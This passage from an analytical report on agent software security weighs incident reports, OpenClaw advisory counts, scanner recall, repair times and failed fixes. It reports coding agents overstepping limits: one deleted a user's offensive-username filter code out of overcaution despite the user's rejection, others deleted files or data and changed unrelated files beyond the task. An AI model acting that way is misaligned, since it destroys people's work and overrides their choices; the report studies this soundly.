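Al Hasan and Biswas tried to separate the causes in a sample of 15 incidents, and attributed nine to the model and six to the harness. Fifteen incidents are too few for a reliable estimate. The researchers also sampled only incidents with the three most common contributing factors, which left out the faulty tool setups that they associate more with the harness. The true share of harness failures could therefore be higher than the 40% in this sample.

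Some cases are easier to decide because the harness failed to enforce a choice it offered the user. In one Claude Code issue, the user was writing a filter for offensive usernames, and the agent treated the word list as harmful content. The user reported that the agent deleted the code even though they selected "No" when asked to approve a change. Al Hasan and Biswas attribute this to an oversensitive model. If the report is accurate, it was also a software bug, because the harness should block any action the user rejects, whatever the model tries to do.

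There is no neutral way to pick a single cause for most other cases. A study of harm to users would lose many of the worst incidents if it left out task-level failures, as the study of 409 framework bugs did. It would also lose the typical GPT-5.6 deletions if it excluded incidents in which the user had turned off the safeguards. Recording every contributing cause, as Zhong and colleagues do, keeps these incidents in the data and lets readers apply their own rule.

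### What user reports leave unverified

Al Hasan and Biswas counted a safety failure as confirmed if a report described one, but they did not repeat the task or inspect the user's computer. Reports often omit the exact prompt, which makes it hard to tell whether the agent ignored an instruction or never received a clear one. They also don't consistently name the model version, so the data can't show whether newer models cause fewer failures. Labels for contextual forgetting fell from 22 in September 2025 to five in January 2026, perhaps because newer models can process longer conversations, but the researchers could not confirm this.

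Severity is uncertain too. In one incident rated critical, an agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code and, according to the user, compromised 23 days of work. The quoted report doesn't mention whether the user had another copy, so it is unclear whether the loss was irreversible. In the forum case, the user worked out the loss of 240 GB from the free disk space after a restart, which shows that a lot of data disappeared but not which command deleted it.

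Like other bug reports, these incident reports come without the usage data needed to calculate how often agents cause harm, and companies may handle some incidents privately. OpenAI described the GPT-5.6 deletions as extremely rare, but the published statements don't include the number of sessions.

Controlled tests do have a known number of attempts. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) measures how often coding agents go beyond what a task requires. In the worst results, agents changed unrelated files in 21.5% of file-management cases and made unintended changes inside existing code in 59.3% of coding cases. On system tasks, they altered the environment in up to 53% of cases, for example by installing software. Many of the extra changes would do little harm, such as the unrequested test or draft files that agents created in up to 79% of runs on system tasks. The results suggest that agents often exceed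 their instructions, but they do not show how often this destroys someone's work.

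## Do advisory counts measure risk or scrutiny?

Advisory counts reflect both risk and scrutiny, and you can't separate the two from the count alone. A project with hundreds of advisories may have badly written code, or it may have many people looking for flaws and maintainers who publish the findings. It is hard to tell, for example, which of these explains the 602 advisories for the personal agent OpenClaw in its first three and a half months under that name.

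### OpenClaw's rapid growth

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that runs on the user's computer and takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. It can run commands, edit files and control a web browser. Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 as Clawdbot and renamed it OpenClaw on 29 January 2026. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) reports that it gained 60,000 GitHub stars within four days and had 250,829 by 3 March, more than any other software project on the site. By late August it had about 388,000, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*.

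Advisories followed almost at once. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) studied 470 of them, which came in three waves up to 15 April. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a total of 602 by 15 May. The last row below is the difference between the two totals.

| Period in 2026 | New advisories | Average per day |
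|---|---|---|
| 31 January to 16 February | 73 | 4.3 |
| 17 to 28 February | 150 | 12.5 |
| 1 March to 15 April | 247 | 5.4 |
| 16 April to 15 May | 132 | 4.4 |

The daily rate of advisories nearly tripled in late February and then fell back. The peak probably reflects how many people were looking for flaws and how quickly the maintainers published advisories, since the code is unlikely to have become three times as flawed for twelve days.

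The credits for the first wave suggest a looser effort than the coordinated audit that Suwansathit and colleagues describe. Fort, in *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures*, checked who had reported those 73 flaws. AISLE, a security company that Fort co-founded, had found 15 of them (21%) with its AI system, and the next five reporters had found between four and nine each. Fort wrote that very few people had been auditing the code. AISLE sells audits, so it has an interest in that claim, but the claim fits well with the 529 further advisories in the next three months.

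### A ranking that changed in two months

Suwansathit and colleagues sorted the advisories by component and compared the 470 with an earlier snapshot of 190 from February.

| Component | February | April | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway, which connects the other parts | 40 (21.1%) | 121 (25.7%) | 81 |
| Messaging channels | 35 (18.4%) | 119 (25.3%) | 84 |
| Command policy, which decides what the agent may run | 46 (24.2%) | 77 (16.4%) | 31 |
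| Tool dispatch, which carries out tool calls | 40 (21.1%) | 69 (14.7%) | 29 |
| Sandbox boundary | 17 (8.9%) | 39 (8.3%) | 22 |
| Plugins and skills | 7 (3.7%) | 28 (6.0%) | 21 |
| Text given to the model | 5 (2.6%) | 11 (2.3%) | 6 |
| Other | 0 | 6 (1.3%) | 6 |

The part of OpenClaw with the most advisories isn't necessarily the weakest. Command policy had the most in February but was third by April. People kept finding flaws there, but 59% of the new advisories concerned the gateway and the messaging channels. Reviewers may have moved on to those parts, or developers may have added more new code there, but the advisories don't show which.

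The researchers conclude that OpenClaw has no central check for trust. Each part of the code makes its own check, so the same mistake can recur many times. OpenClaw has separate code for connecting to each of 15 messaging platforms, and 13 of the February advisories came from the same error in that code. It identified approved senders by names that users could change, rather than by permanent account numbers. The researchers believe that one shared check would have prevented all 13.

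The command-policy advisories also share a cause. OpenClaw evaluated a command by its text, but the same command can be written in many ways, which led to many related but separate flaws. For these two components, the number of advisories partly measures how often the developers repeated a design mistake.

A count can also understate risk. An attacker could combine the vulnerabilities in three of the advisories, each rated moderate or high, to take control of the computer running OpenClaw. Li and colleagues also report that investigators eventually identified 1,184 malicious skills, which are add-ons that give the agent new instructions, in OpenClaw's marketplace. A user who installs one is at risk even if OpenClaw's own code has no flaws.

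### How much a scanner finds

Running the same automated scanner on all projects could make comparisons fairer, but the study by Zhang, Li and colleagues suggests that the results would depend heavily on the scanner's rules.

The team wrote ClawAudit, a set of additional rules for two widely used code scanners, Semgrep and CodeQL. To test it, they built a benchmark called OpenClawBench from the 602 advisories. They excluded 130 because they could not recover the code change that fixed the flaw, mostly because the database they used had not yet processed the advisory or had no link to the change. Another 26 had no JavaScript or TypeScript code to scan. That left 446. (The paper's appendix says that only 365 advisories had a link to a fix, which conflicts with these figures.)

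The researchers wrote their rules using the 229 advisories published before 1 April and tested them on the 217 published later, so they could not simply fit the rules to the test cases. They measured recall, the share of known vulnerabilities that a scanner detects.

| Scanner | Detected with standard rules | Detected with ClawAudit added |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 47 of 217 (21.7%) | 145 of 217 (66.8%) |
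| CodeQL | 30 of 217 (13.8%) | 163 of 217 (75.1%) |

Together, the two standard scanners detected only 31.3% of the test vulnerabilities. One reason may be that OpenClaw's maintainers check new code with both scanners, which would remove some detectable flaws before anyone reports them. The researchers themselves attribute the low rate to the scanners' standard rules, which target conventional web applications and don't recognise the operations that matter in an agent.

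The improvement is probably smaller than it looks. The test counted a vulnerability as detected if the scanner raised any alert in a file that the fix had changed, even if the alert concerned something else. Rules that raise more alerts will therefore score higher partly by chance, and the size of this effect can't be measured because the benchmark has no safe code for comparison.

On the complete OpenClaw code from June 2026, Semgrep with the new rules raised 3,473 alerts and CodeQL 3,756. One reviewer checked 25 from each and judged three in each sample to be real, a precision of 12%. "Real" means the code matched the risky pattern, which doesn't prove that an attacker could use it. Applying the 12% to all the alerts would not give a sound estimate of the remaining flaws, because the sample was spread across the rules and the rules that raised the most alerts produced no real findings in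 it.

Recall is also a limited measure of what remains undiscovered, because the benchmark contains only published vulnerabilities. A scanner could detect all 446 and still miss every flaw that people have overlooked.

### PraisonAI and LangChain

Advisory counts can differ greatly between projects. In *It's Not Just XSS Anymore*, an analysis for the security company Safety, Costa counted advisories for Python packages in the first half of 2026. PraisonAI, a framework for building teams of agents, had 120 across its three packages. LangChain and its related packages had six, although LangChain is far better known.

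GitHub's data broadly supports this contrast, but not the exact numbers. Ecosyste.ms' *Security Advisories for PraisonAI in pypi*, which mirrors GitHub's database, listed 67 advisories for the main PraisonAI package in late July, while Costa counted 76. The page covers only that package, so it can't be used to check the total of 120.

LangChain's records are scattered across several sources. GitLab's *CVE-2026-44843* (2026), DepScope, Chainguard and OSV (2026) each describe a different flaw in its core package, all apparently from 2026. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Langchain package* and *Advisories for Pypi/Langchain-Anthropic package* each add one for that year, making six, though some of the entries give only the year and may fall outside Costa's period. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Langgraph package* has a seventh, if LangGraph belongs to the family. The gap between the two projects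 is therefore real, even if "120 to 6" is too precise.

### Four explanations for a high count

A simple formula helps to separate the possible causes:

$$A = F \times d \times p \times s$$

Here $A$ is the number of advisories, $F$ the number of flaws in the software, $d$ the share that someone discovers, $p$ the share of discovered flaws that the project publishes, and $s$ the average number of advisories per published flaw.

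A project can have more flaws than another but fewer advisories. Suppose one project has 100 flaws and people discover 60% of them. The maintainers publish 90% of those, with an average of 1.5 advisories per flaw, for a total of 81 advisories. Another project has 300 flaws, but people discover only 5%, and the maintainers publish 40% of those with one advisory each, for a total of six. These numbers are invented, but the published data for most projects don't rule them out.

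High advisory counts may reflect more flaws. The flyingpenguin blog post *OpenClaw is Cooked* treats 433 CVE records in five months as proof of bad software, and argues that authorization flaws return with every new integration. This second argument fits the diagnosis of scattered trust checks. PraisonAI's advisories also look serious, since Costa rates 83% of the 120 as high or critical, compared with 33% of the 446 in OpenClawBench. The titles in the Ecosyste.ms list mention web servers, chat bots, sandboxes and a browser extension, each of which gives an attacker another way in.

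A lack of scrutiny doesn't fully explain LangChain's low count. *LangDrained* (Tokarev, 2026) describes several months of research on LangChain and LangGraph that found three vulnerabilities, one critical and two high-severity. But LangChain dates from 2022, and researchers had reported many of its flaws before 2026. A six-month count favours an older project whose worst period came earlier. PraisonAI probably had more undiscovered flaws than LangChain at the start of 2026, but the advisories don't show that it had 20 times as many.

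The best test would be to have the same reviewers spend equal time on each project. None of these sources reports such a comparison.

A well-known project attracts more people who want credit for finding flaws. OpenClaw's account of its security work calls every CVE against the project "a career trophy". Vincent Koc, second on Fort's list of reporters, told GitHub that he had turned to security to get Steinberger's attention. He later became the OpenClaw Foundation's chief architect.

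AI tools have also made it much easier to search for bugs. In Adventures in Nodeland's *Triaging the AI Horde* (2026), an open-source maintainer describes reviewing 20 to 40 security reports a week, almost all written by AI. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) cites an estimate that a popular project used to get two or three reports a week, each taking two to eight hours to review. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer, Steinberger said OpenClaw averaged about 16.6 reports a day. At two to eight hours each, reviewing those would take 33 to 133 hours every day.

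The overlap between searchers can give a rough idea of how much they have missed. Biologists use this method to estimate animal populations. If two independent searchers find $n_1$ and $n_2$ flaws, and $m$ of these are the same, the estimated total is

$$F \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

If two searchers find 30 and 20 flaws with ten in common, the estimated total is 60, but if they have one in common, it is 600. In Fort's table, the credits for the 73 advisories add up to 75, so very few flaws had more than one credited source. This suggests that many flaws were still undiscovered in February, and the following months confirmed it. The method gives no reliable figure here, though, because maintainers may reject a duplicate report without crediting its author, and searchers may have concentrated on different parts of the code.

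By 30 April, OpenClaw had received 1,309 reports, published 535 as advisories and closed 746 as invalid. Reports marked critical were less likely to be published: of 109, the maintainers published 14 and closed 95. They often rejected reports of intended behaviour, such as an agent running commands. They also regard OpenClaw as a tool for one trusted user, so they don't count it as a flaw if people who share an agent can all use its tools. Another project might draw this line differently and publish more or fewer advisories for the same software. Outsiders can't easily check the 746 rejections, and a team handling this many reports may have dismissed some real flaws.

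Vulnerability counts also depend on which records researchers use. Publishing a GitHub advisory takes little effort, while a CVE identifier requires an outside authority or a further request. Gooding (2026) reports in *OpenClaw Advisory Surge Highlights Gaps Between GHSA and CVE Tracking* that 170 of OpenClaw's more than 200 advisories had no CVE when a security company offered to help assign identifiers. One maintainer replied that GitHub advisories were "fine at this stage". By early June, Radical Notion's *npm openclaw Vulnerabilities* listed 401 CVE records. A study based on CVEs would have found few vulnerabilities in early March and hundreds by June, largely because of paperwork.

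Costa counted only advisories that GitHub had reviewed, which adds another filter. GitHub reviewed 4,101 advisories in 2025, the fewest since 2021. GitHub's *A year of open source vulnerability trends* attributes this to its staff reviewing far fewer old vulnerabilities. The number of newly reported vulnerabilities did not fall.

Advisory counts depend on how finely flaws are split into separate entries. OpenClaw's 13 advisories about changeable sender names could have been one advisory about a missing shared check. The CVE rules favour separate entries if maintainers can fix each flaw independently, so 13 is a defensible count, but it makes OpenClaw look worse than a project with the same mistake in one place. PraisonAI's list includes two advisories about automatically loading the same file and two about unsigned messages to its Linear bot. At least five others concern incomplete or bypassed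 fixes for earlier flaws. By contrast, GitLab's entry for the LangChain package for Anthropic's models combines problems in several components.

Some extra entries are duplicates. GitLab's *Advisories for Nuget/Openclaw package* includes an advisory that its publisher withdrew because another already described the flaw. Counting distinct causes would reduce this problem, but researchers would have to agree on what counts as one cause. Counting code fixes would be easier to automate, but developers can split or combine those too.

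### From flaws to harm

Even a perfect count of flaws would not measure risk, which also depends on how many people run the affected feature, whether attackers can reach it, and whether they try. OpenClaw's maintainers say most of their security work addresses setups with several users, which most people don't have. A flaw that lets one user impersonate another does little harm on a single-user laptop but could be serious in a company's shared chat.

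Records of actual attacks would be closer to what users need to know. Radical Notion found that 11 of OpenClaw's 401 CVEs had a public exploit and that none were in the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. Radical Notion's *MervinPraison PraisonAI Vulnerabilities* lists 46 CVEs for PraisonAI, of which 42 had a public exploit and none were in the catalogue. PraisonAI's flaws may be easier to attack, or the people who reported them may only have published demonstrations more often. The catalogue covers confirmed cases, so an attack on someone's home computer might never appear there.

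### Fixes that leave no advisory

Maintainers can also fix a vulnerability without publishing an advisory, either to avoid attention or because they consider it an ordinary bug. These silent fixes lower $p$ in the formula and make a project look safer than it was.

Repairs can happen outside the advisory system, as a scan of PraisonAI shows. According to elfrost's *MervinPraison/PraisonAI* (2026), the scan's author posted five findings as a public issue in May. PraisonAI's own agent proposed a fix within about 50 minutes, and the maintainer later accepted it. Because this process didn't require an advisory, a study based only on advisories could miss all five findings. However, the findings came from a scanner and may not be vulnerabilities that an attacker could use.

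Silent fixes are a problem for users as well as researchers. People who rely on security alerts may keep running an old version because they received no alert that an update fixes a vulnerability. Attackers can still find the vulnerability by reading the public code changes.

To estimate how often this happens, researchers could randomly sample code changes from several projects, identify the vulnerability fixes without consulting advisories, and then check how many of those fixes have one. OpenClawBench can't provide this estimate because it starts from published advisories. Without such a sample, it is unclear whether a framework with six advisories had six vulnerabilities or dozens, most of them fixed without an advisory.

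## How long do security fixes take?

When developers of agent projects fix a vulnerability, they usually do so within weeks. In Shen and colleagues' data, the median was 11 days for the 159 vulnerabilities that developers acted on. Developers had done nothing about another 62, and counting those as slower puts the median between 11 and 50 days. Users are protected only once they install the new version.

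### When the clock starts and stops

Up to six events mark the life of a vulnerability:

1. Introduction: a developer adds the flaw to the code.
2. Private report: someone tells the maintainers about it.
3. Disclosure: the vulnerability becomes public, usually through an advisory or an open issue.
4. Fixing commit: a developer changes the code to remove the flaw.
5. Release: the maintainers publish a version that contains the change.
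6. Adoption: dependent projects and users switch to that version.

*Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (Sridharkumar, Al Hajj Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) examined 94 vulnerabilities in all kinds of software, chosen because they were disclosed at least a year after the first trace of the problem in the project's records. Six became public before there was a fix, and developers fixed another six before anyone reported them. The median time to a patch was nine days, but the median time to disclosure was 619 days, so the same maintainers can look fast or very slow depending on which interval is measured.

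Measuring from disclosure to release is especially misleading when maintainers coordinate the two. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) compares programs that isolate AI-run code from the rest of a computer. For some of them, the advisory and the fixed version nearly always come out on the same day, which makes the interval zero however long the maintainers worked on the fix in private. If they fix a flaw quietly and publish the advisory months later, the interval is negative. Coordinated timing seems to be common elsewhere. *X.js* (2026) reports that in Node.js packages, 90% of the 2026 patches came out in the 30 days before the advisory.

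It would be better to start from the date of the private report, but that date is rarely public. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) found no such date in open records for any of 3,756 vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation. The date of the fix can also be missing. Zhang and colleagues could not recover the fixing commits for 130 OpenClaw advisories.

A fix also doesn't help most users until it is released. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) covers 332 vulnerabilities in Java packages that developers fixed without drawing attention to them. In 40 cases, the fix was in the public code but not in a release when the vulnerability was disclosed, so attackers could read it before users could install it in the normal way.

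This gap is probably short for coding agents. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, found that Codex, Gemini CLI, OpenCode and Qwen Code each averaged at least ten releases a week, while the code editor VS Code averaged less than one. But many of these releases are previews. Only about 43 of Qwen Code's 288 releases seem to have been stable, so users who install only stable releases may wait longer than the average suggests.

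The main studies of agent software and its surroundings measure four different intervals:

| Study | Clock starts | Clock stops | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Not defined, probably the report to developers | First measure against the flaw | 159 vulnerabilities in agent projects |
| Shi and colleagues | Earliest public report | Fixing commit | 41 vulnerabilities in MCP servers |
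| Liu and colleagues | Opening of an issue | Closing of the issue | Closed issues in eight frameworks |
| *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* | Release of a fixed package | Merging of the update | 79 updates in language-model projects |

### Repair times for agents and MCP servers

For the 159 vulnerabilities that developers acted on, a quarter of the repairs took two days or less, half took 11 days or less, and three quarters took 50 days or less. The slowest took 209 days. The mean was 30.3 days, nearly three times the median, because a minority of slow repairs raised it.

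Of the 221 vulnerabilities, 133 (60%) got a response within 60 days, which Shen and colleagues call "high-priority", and another 26 got one later. The 60-day limit is the researchers' judgement, and people who report vulnerabilities often allow more time. Padilla gave MCP server developers 90 days before going public. The Zero Day Initiative, which passes vulnerability reports to software makers, gives them 120 days, according to *SoK* (2026), a review of how well language models find vulnerabilities. The label may also mislead, since an easy fix can be quick without being given priority.

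This study measures the time until the first "mitigation", which need not be a change to the faulty code. Developers added a security warning in 25 cases and moved risky code to a package marked as experimental in 12, sometimes along with other measures. Where they did nothing else, an actual repair would take longer, and many of the measures left the flaw exploitable.

Shi and colleagues found that maintainers of MCP servers took an average of 37.3 days to fix 41 vulnerabilities. The other 12 had been public for an average of 92.3 days when data collection ended. Maintainers gave 33 of the 53 vulnerabilities (62%) a high-priority response and fixed another eight more slowly. They answered nine reports without fixing the flaw and did not respond to three.

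The 62% is close to the 60% for agent projects. The means of 37.3 and 30.3 days are also fairly close, and the difference doesn't show that MCP maintainers are slower, because the studies measure time differently and a few long delays can change a mean. Comparing the 37.3 days with the median of 11 would be even more misleading, because Shi and colleagues report no median, and theirs could also be far below the mean.

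Measuring fix time from the first public report leaves out any earlier private work. If a maintainer spent two months on a private report and then published the fix and the advisory together, those two months would not count. The researchers don't explain how they handled fixes that came before the first public report.

### Counting the vulnerabilities that are still open

If a vulnerability is still open when a study ends, its repair time is censored, meaning researchers know only that the repair will take longer than the time that has already passed. Leaving such cases out makes repairs look faster, because slow repairs are the most likely to be unfinished.

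The calculations below use the two teams' published figures but do not come from their papers. For the MCP servers, the average time that all 53 vulnerabilities had spent open is

$$\frac{41 \times 37.3 + 12 \times 92.3}{53} \approx 50 \text{ days}$$

This is a third higher than the mean for fixed cases, and it is a minimum, because 12 of the clocks were still running.

According to the published figures for the agent projects, half of the 159 mitigated vulnerabilities were mitigated within 11 days and three quarters within 50 days. Another 62 were still open. If all the open cases count as slower than the mitigated ones, the median of all 221 is the 111th fastest, about 70% of the way through the mitigated cases, so it lies between 11 and 50 days.

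The same method shows how many vulnerabilities still had no measure after a given time. The last column assumes that all open cases had been open for at least 209 days.

| Days | Still open, among the 159 mitigated | Still open, among all 221 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 82% |
| 11 | 50% | 64% |
| 50 | 25% | 46% |
| 60 | 16% | 40% |
| 209 | 0% | 28% |

After 209 days, fewer than three quarters of the vulnerabilities in the whole sample had some mitigation. Someone who read only the published quartiles would expect developers to reach three quarters within 50 days.

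The last column is a rough survival curve, which shows the share of cases in which an event has not yet happened. Medical researchers use such curves for patients who are still alive when a trial ends. The usual method, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, can also handle cases that researchers have followed for different lengths of time:

$$\hat{S}(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

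Here $\hat{S}(t)$ is the estimated share of vulnerabilities still open after time $t$. At each time $t_i$ when a fix occurs, $d_i$ is the number of fixes and $n_i$ is the number of vulnerabilities still open and under observation just before $t_i$.

Suppose developers fix three of five vulnerabilities, on days 5, 10 and 30. The other two are still open when the study ends, one after 20 days and one after 60. The fix on day 5 leaves 80% open, and the fix on day 10 leaves 60%. The vulnerability with 20 days of data then drops out without counting as fixed, which leaves two under observation. Developers fix one of those on day 30, so the estimated share still open halves to 30%. This is the first time the estimate falls below 50%, so the estimated median time to fix is 30 days, compared with 10 days for the three fixed cases alone.

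The method assumes that cases that drop out would have been fixed at the same rate as those still under observation. This is reasonable for a recent report that maintainers haven't reached yet, but less so for an abandoned project or a rejected report. With enough of these, the curve levels off above zero, and the question becomes why some flaws are never fixed.

### Why some reports never lead to a fix

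Of the 62 vulnerabilities that agent developers had not acted on, 52 are in a category called "no response", although it includes reports that developers disputed as well as those they ignored. In the other ten cases, most of them model-to-tool flaws, developers acknowledged some risk but changed nothing. Shen and colleagues collected some of the developers' reasons.

Langflow, a tool for building agent applications, let people run Python code. A developer said that even a sandbox would not protect the system, because "there are too many ways to escape it", and that administrators should not let clients run code. LlamaIndex's developer took a similar view of text-to-SQL features.

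MetaGPT's developer was more receptive and called the report reasonable "in a certain sense", but saw a trade-off between security and functionality. MetaGPT has to run the software it writes in order to test it. If a user asks for a program that cleans up old files, a proper test will involve deleting files, so a rule against deletion would prevent MetaGPT from testing the program.

There is a good case for leaving some of this to the deployer, the person or company that runs the finished application. Unlike the framework's maintainers, the deployer knows whether a tool will run on a researcher's laptop or a public website, and can limit the damage with permissions that no prompt can override. A weak filter in the framework might make things worse if deployers trusted it and dropped their own precautions.

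However, Shen and colleagues doubt that users have the expertise to configure such tools safely, especially when they care more about convenience than safety. Maintainers can protect every new installation with one change, whereas thousands of deployers would each have to discover and deal with the danger. Although a perfect defence is impossible, maintainers could still make database access read-only by default, or divide a general code-running tool into narrower ones for loading, processing and plotting data, as the researchers suggest.

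Isolation only partly solves the problem for either side. Running the code in a container, a restricted and separate environment, protects the rest of the computer. But the researchers point out that a service with millions of users can't easily create a container for every session. Containers also don't suit tools meant to change a real database or phone, and someone still has to decide whether the container may connect to the internet.

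The maintainers' argument is strongest for a tool that openly runs code and that deployers must switch on. It is weaker for a feature that seems to answer questions about data, since a developer may not realise that it can also delete the data. In that case, maintainers are responsible for a safe default, and deployers can choose to add permissions. These disputes also affect the statistics. Accepting all the maintainers' objections would remove the disputed cases from the 221, while rejecting them would mean counting those cases as open. The range of 11 to 50 days for the median covers both possibilities.

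Many other delays arise from practical problems rather than principle. Among the 94 slow cases from general open-source software, Sridharkumar and colleagues found 27 in which maintainers underestimated the problem, gave other work priority or debated whether it was a vulnerability. Sixteen involved inactive projects, and in eight the developers disagreed about how to fix the problem. Lack of time or people played a part in four cases, and lack of expertise in two. The maintainers of Glances, a system-monitoring program, acknowledged a report from February 2017 and scheduled a fix, but postponed it from version to version until July 2021.

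MCP servers seem particularly exposed to such delays. Padilla produced 68 advisories in about ten weeks and found that most server authors were individual developers. Many had no security contact and no process for handling reports, so a warning could easily go unread. Large numbers of reports are harder for any maintainer to handle. *SoK* found that most vulnerabilities that researchers report in bulk remain unfixed.

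### Ordinary issues as a comparison

Repair times for ordinary problems could show whether vulnerabilities take unusually long to fix. Liu and colleagues found that issue resolution times varied widely across eight multi-agent frameworks, with a median of about one day for LlamaIndex and more than ten days for Semantic Kernel and Haystack. The mean was higher than the median in every framework because some issues took much longer to resolve.

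The median of 11 days for agent vulnerabilities is similar to the figures for the slowest of these frameworks. That doesn't establish that vulnerabilities take longer to resolve than other problems, because the two studies cover different projects, and an issue can be a simple question that someone answers in an hour. A fair test would compare vulnerabilities with other bugs of similar difficulty in the same project.

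Censoring is a problem here too, since Liu and colleagues collected only closed issues. Figures from coding agents suggest how much this can matter. By February 2026, according to Ben Sghaier and colleagues, developers had closed 82% of the issues for Gemini CLI but only 54% of those for OpenCode. If open issues count as slower than closed ones, the median closing time for all of Gemini CLI's issues is at the 61st percentile of its closed issues, while OpenCode's is at the 93rd. A median based only on closed issues would therefore make OpenCode look much faster than it is.

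An issue can also be closed without being fixed. *Characterizing Visual Accessibility Issues in AI Developer Tools* (2026) examined reports from people who had trouble seeing or reading the interfaces of coding tools. Automated accounts closed 73.8% of the reports about Claude Code, and only 11.3% of its closed reports had the status "completed". People closed all of the closed Codex reports, and two thirds of those had that status. The shares may differ for security issues, but when software closes most issues in a tracker, the time to closure mainly depends on how the project configured that software.

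### Updating dependent projects

A fix in a package does not reach the programs that use it until their developers or users update. Many rely on automatic alerts, which may be delayed until GitHub reviews the advisory. *Characterizing and Modeling the GitHub Security Advisories Review Pipeline* (2026) measures this delay.

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* gives some idea of how long projects take to adopt security fixes in the packages they use. It covers 52 open-source projects for language models themselves, rather than for agents, and their Python packages. Of the 100 vulnerability fixes that the researchers confirmed, 79 updated a package to another version. Half of these updates came within 11 days of the fixed version's release. Few came after about 100 days, and the slowest took 502 days.

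This median has the same weakness as the one for agent projects. Although the researchers used the Kaplan–Meier method, they included only updates that developers eventually merged, which leaves out projects that never updated. Only nine of the 52 projects had any vulnerability-related pull requests, and popular projects had many more of them. The 11-day median therefore mainly describes a few well-known projects that pay attention to vulnerable packages.

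In the other projects, many updates seem never to happen. Of the 33 projects that listed their packages in a configuration file, 25 (76%) allowed at least one version with a known vulnerability. Among the individual package entries, 20% of those that named one exact version and 29% of those that allowed a range included a vulnerable version. The 29% figure probably overstates the danger, because a new installation normally gets the latest version in the range, whereas an exact version stays in place until someone changes it.

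An outdated package is not necessarily dangerous, since the project may never use the faulty part. The researchers did not test whether the projects used these parts. Some of the projects may also be research code that nobody maintains or runs any more.

The study also measured how long vulnerabilities existed before disclosure, which the repair times for agents and MCP servers leave out. Half of the 890 vulnerabilities in the packages had existed for more than 56.2 months. This figure is probably too low, because it excludes flaws that are still undiscovered. Agent frameworks are too young for a direct comparison, since even LangChain has existed for less than 56.2 months. But if their flaws stay hidden for even a fraction of this period, users are exposed for much longer before a report than between the report and the fix.

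## How often do fixes fail or cause new bugs?

Two studies checked whether repairs worked. The flaw remained exploitable after 27% of attempted repairs in agent projects and 10% in MCP servers. There seem to be no comparable figures for how often fixes in agent frameworks cause new bugs or how often old flaws come back.

### Incomplete fixes, regressive fixes and later regressions

Suppose an agent's deletion tool accepts paths outside the project folder, and a developer tries to fix it. An incomplete fix leaves the vulnerability exploitable, for example because the developer adds a check to the deletion tool but forgets another tool that can also remove files. A regressive fix introduces a new flaw or breaks something that worked, for example by rejecting valid paths inside the project. In a later regression, the fix works until someone rewrites the file-handling code months afterwards and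 drops the check, which reopens the old flaw.

To find an incomplete fix, researchers have to test every route to the dangerous operation in the repaired version. To find a regressive fix, they have to trace a new bug back to the change that caused it. To find a later regression, they have to repeat the original test on later versions.

Simpler measures of whether a fix failed can mislead. *SWE-CI* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI models maintain software, defines a regression as a code change that makes a previously passing test fail. This can be checked automatically, but only for behaviour that has a test. A second patch for the same vulnerability isn't a reliable sign that the first one failed, either. Qi, Li and Wang (2026), in *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?*, examined 1,646 open-source vulnerabilities with several recorded patches. About half had more than one patch because developers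 repaired separate branches or projects.

### Repairs that left the flaw open

Shen and colleagues examined 159 measures that developers had taken against vulnerabilities in agent projects and judged that 43 left the flaw exploitable. Another 12 worked only if users configured the software correctly, and 104 closed the flaw entirely. Developers had not acted on a further 62 vulnerabilities, so they had fully closed 47% of the 221 in the sample.

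Shi and colleagues used similar categories for MCP servers and judged that four of 41 repairs had left the flaw exploitable.

| | Agent projects | MCP servers |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted repairs | 159 | 41 |
| Still exploitable | 43 (27.0%) | 4 (9.8%) |
| 95% interval | 21 to 34% | 4 to 23% |
| **Method of repair** | | |
| Filtering of unsafe input or code | 93 | 17 |
| Safer rewrite of the feature | 34 | 19 |
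| Security warning | 25 | 0 |
| Removal of the feature | 13 | 3 |
| Move to an experimental package | 12 | 0 |
| Isolated environment | 2 | 2 |

The methods for agent projects add up to more than 159 because developers sometimes combined them.

The intervals do not come from the papers. They use the Wilson method, which works better than simpler formulas for small samples:

$$\frac{k + \frac{1}{2}z^2 \pm z\sqrt{\frac{k(n-k)}{n} + \frac{1}{4}z^2}}{n + z^2}$$

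Here $k$ is the number of repairs that failed, $n$ is the number of attempted repairs, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The method treats the repairs as independent, but some are in the same project or even the same code, so the real uncertainty is larger.

The two samples include different kinds of repair, so these figures don't show that MCP developers make better repairs. Shen and colleagues counted security warnings and moves to an experimental package as attempts at mitigation, and 17 of their 43 failed attempts used only these measures. None of the 41 MCP repairs was of this kind. Excluding such attempts leaves 26 failures in agent projects, or 18% to 21% of the remaining attempts, depending on how many successful attempts are also excluded. With only 41 MCP repairs, chance could easily explain the difference between that share and the 10% failure rate for MCP.

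The software also differs. Many MCP servers pass a few arguments to one existing program, and a developer can often make that step safe with a modest rewrite. But an agent framework may have to run whatever code a model writes.

Filtering accounts for most of the other failures. In 24 of the 43 failures, developers had added rules to block unsafe input or code, but the rules were incomplete and attackers could get around them. Developers used filtering 93 times, so it failed about a quarter of the time. Shen and colleagues think filtering is popular because it takes only a few extra checks and no major changes to the code. Rewriting, removing or isolating the risky feature seems to have worked much better. Developers used these methods 49 times, and only two of the 43 failures had a cause other than incomplete filtering or relying solely on warnings and relocation.

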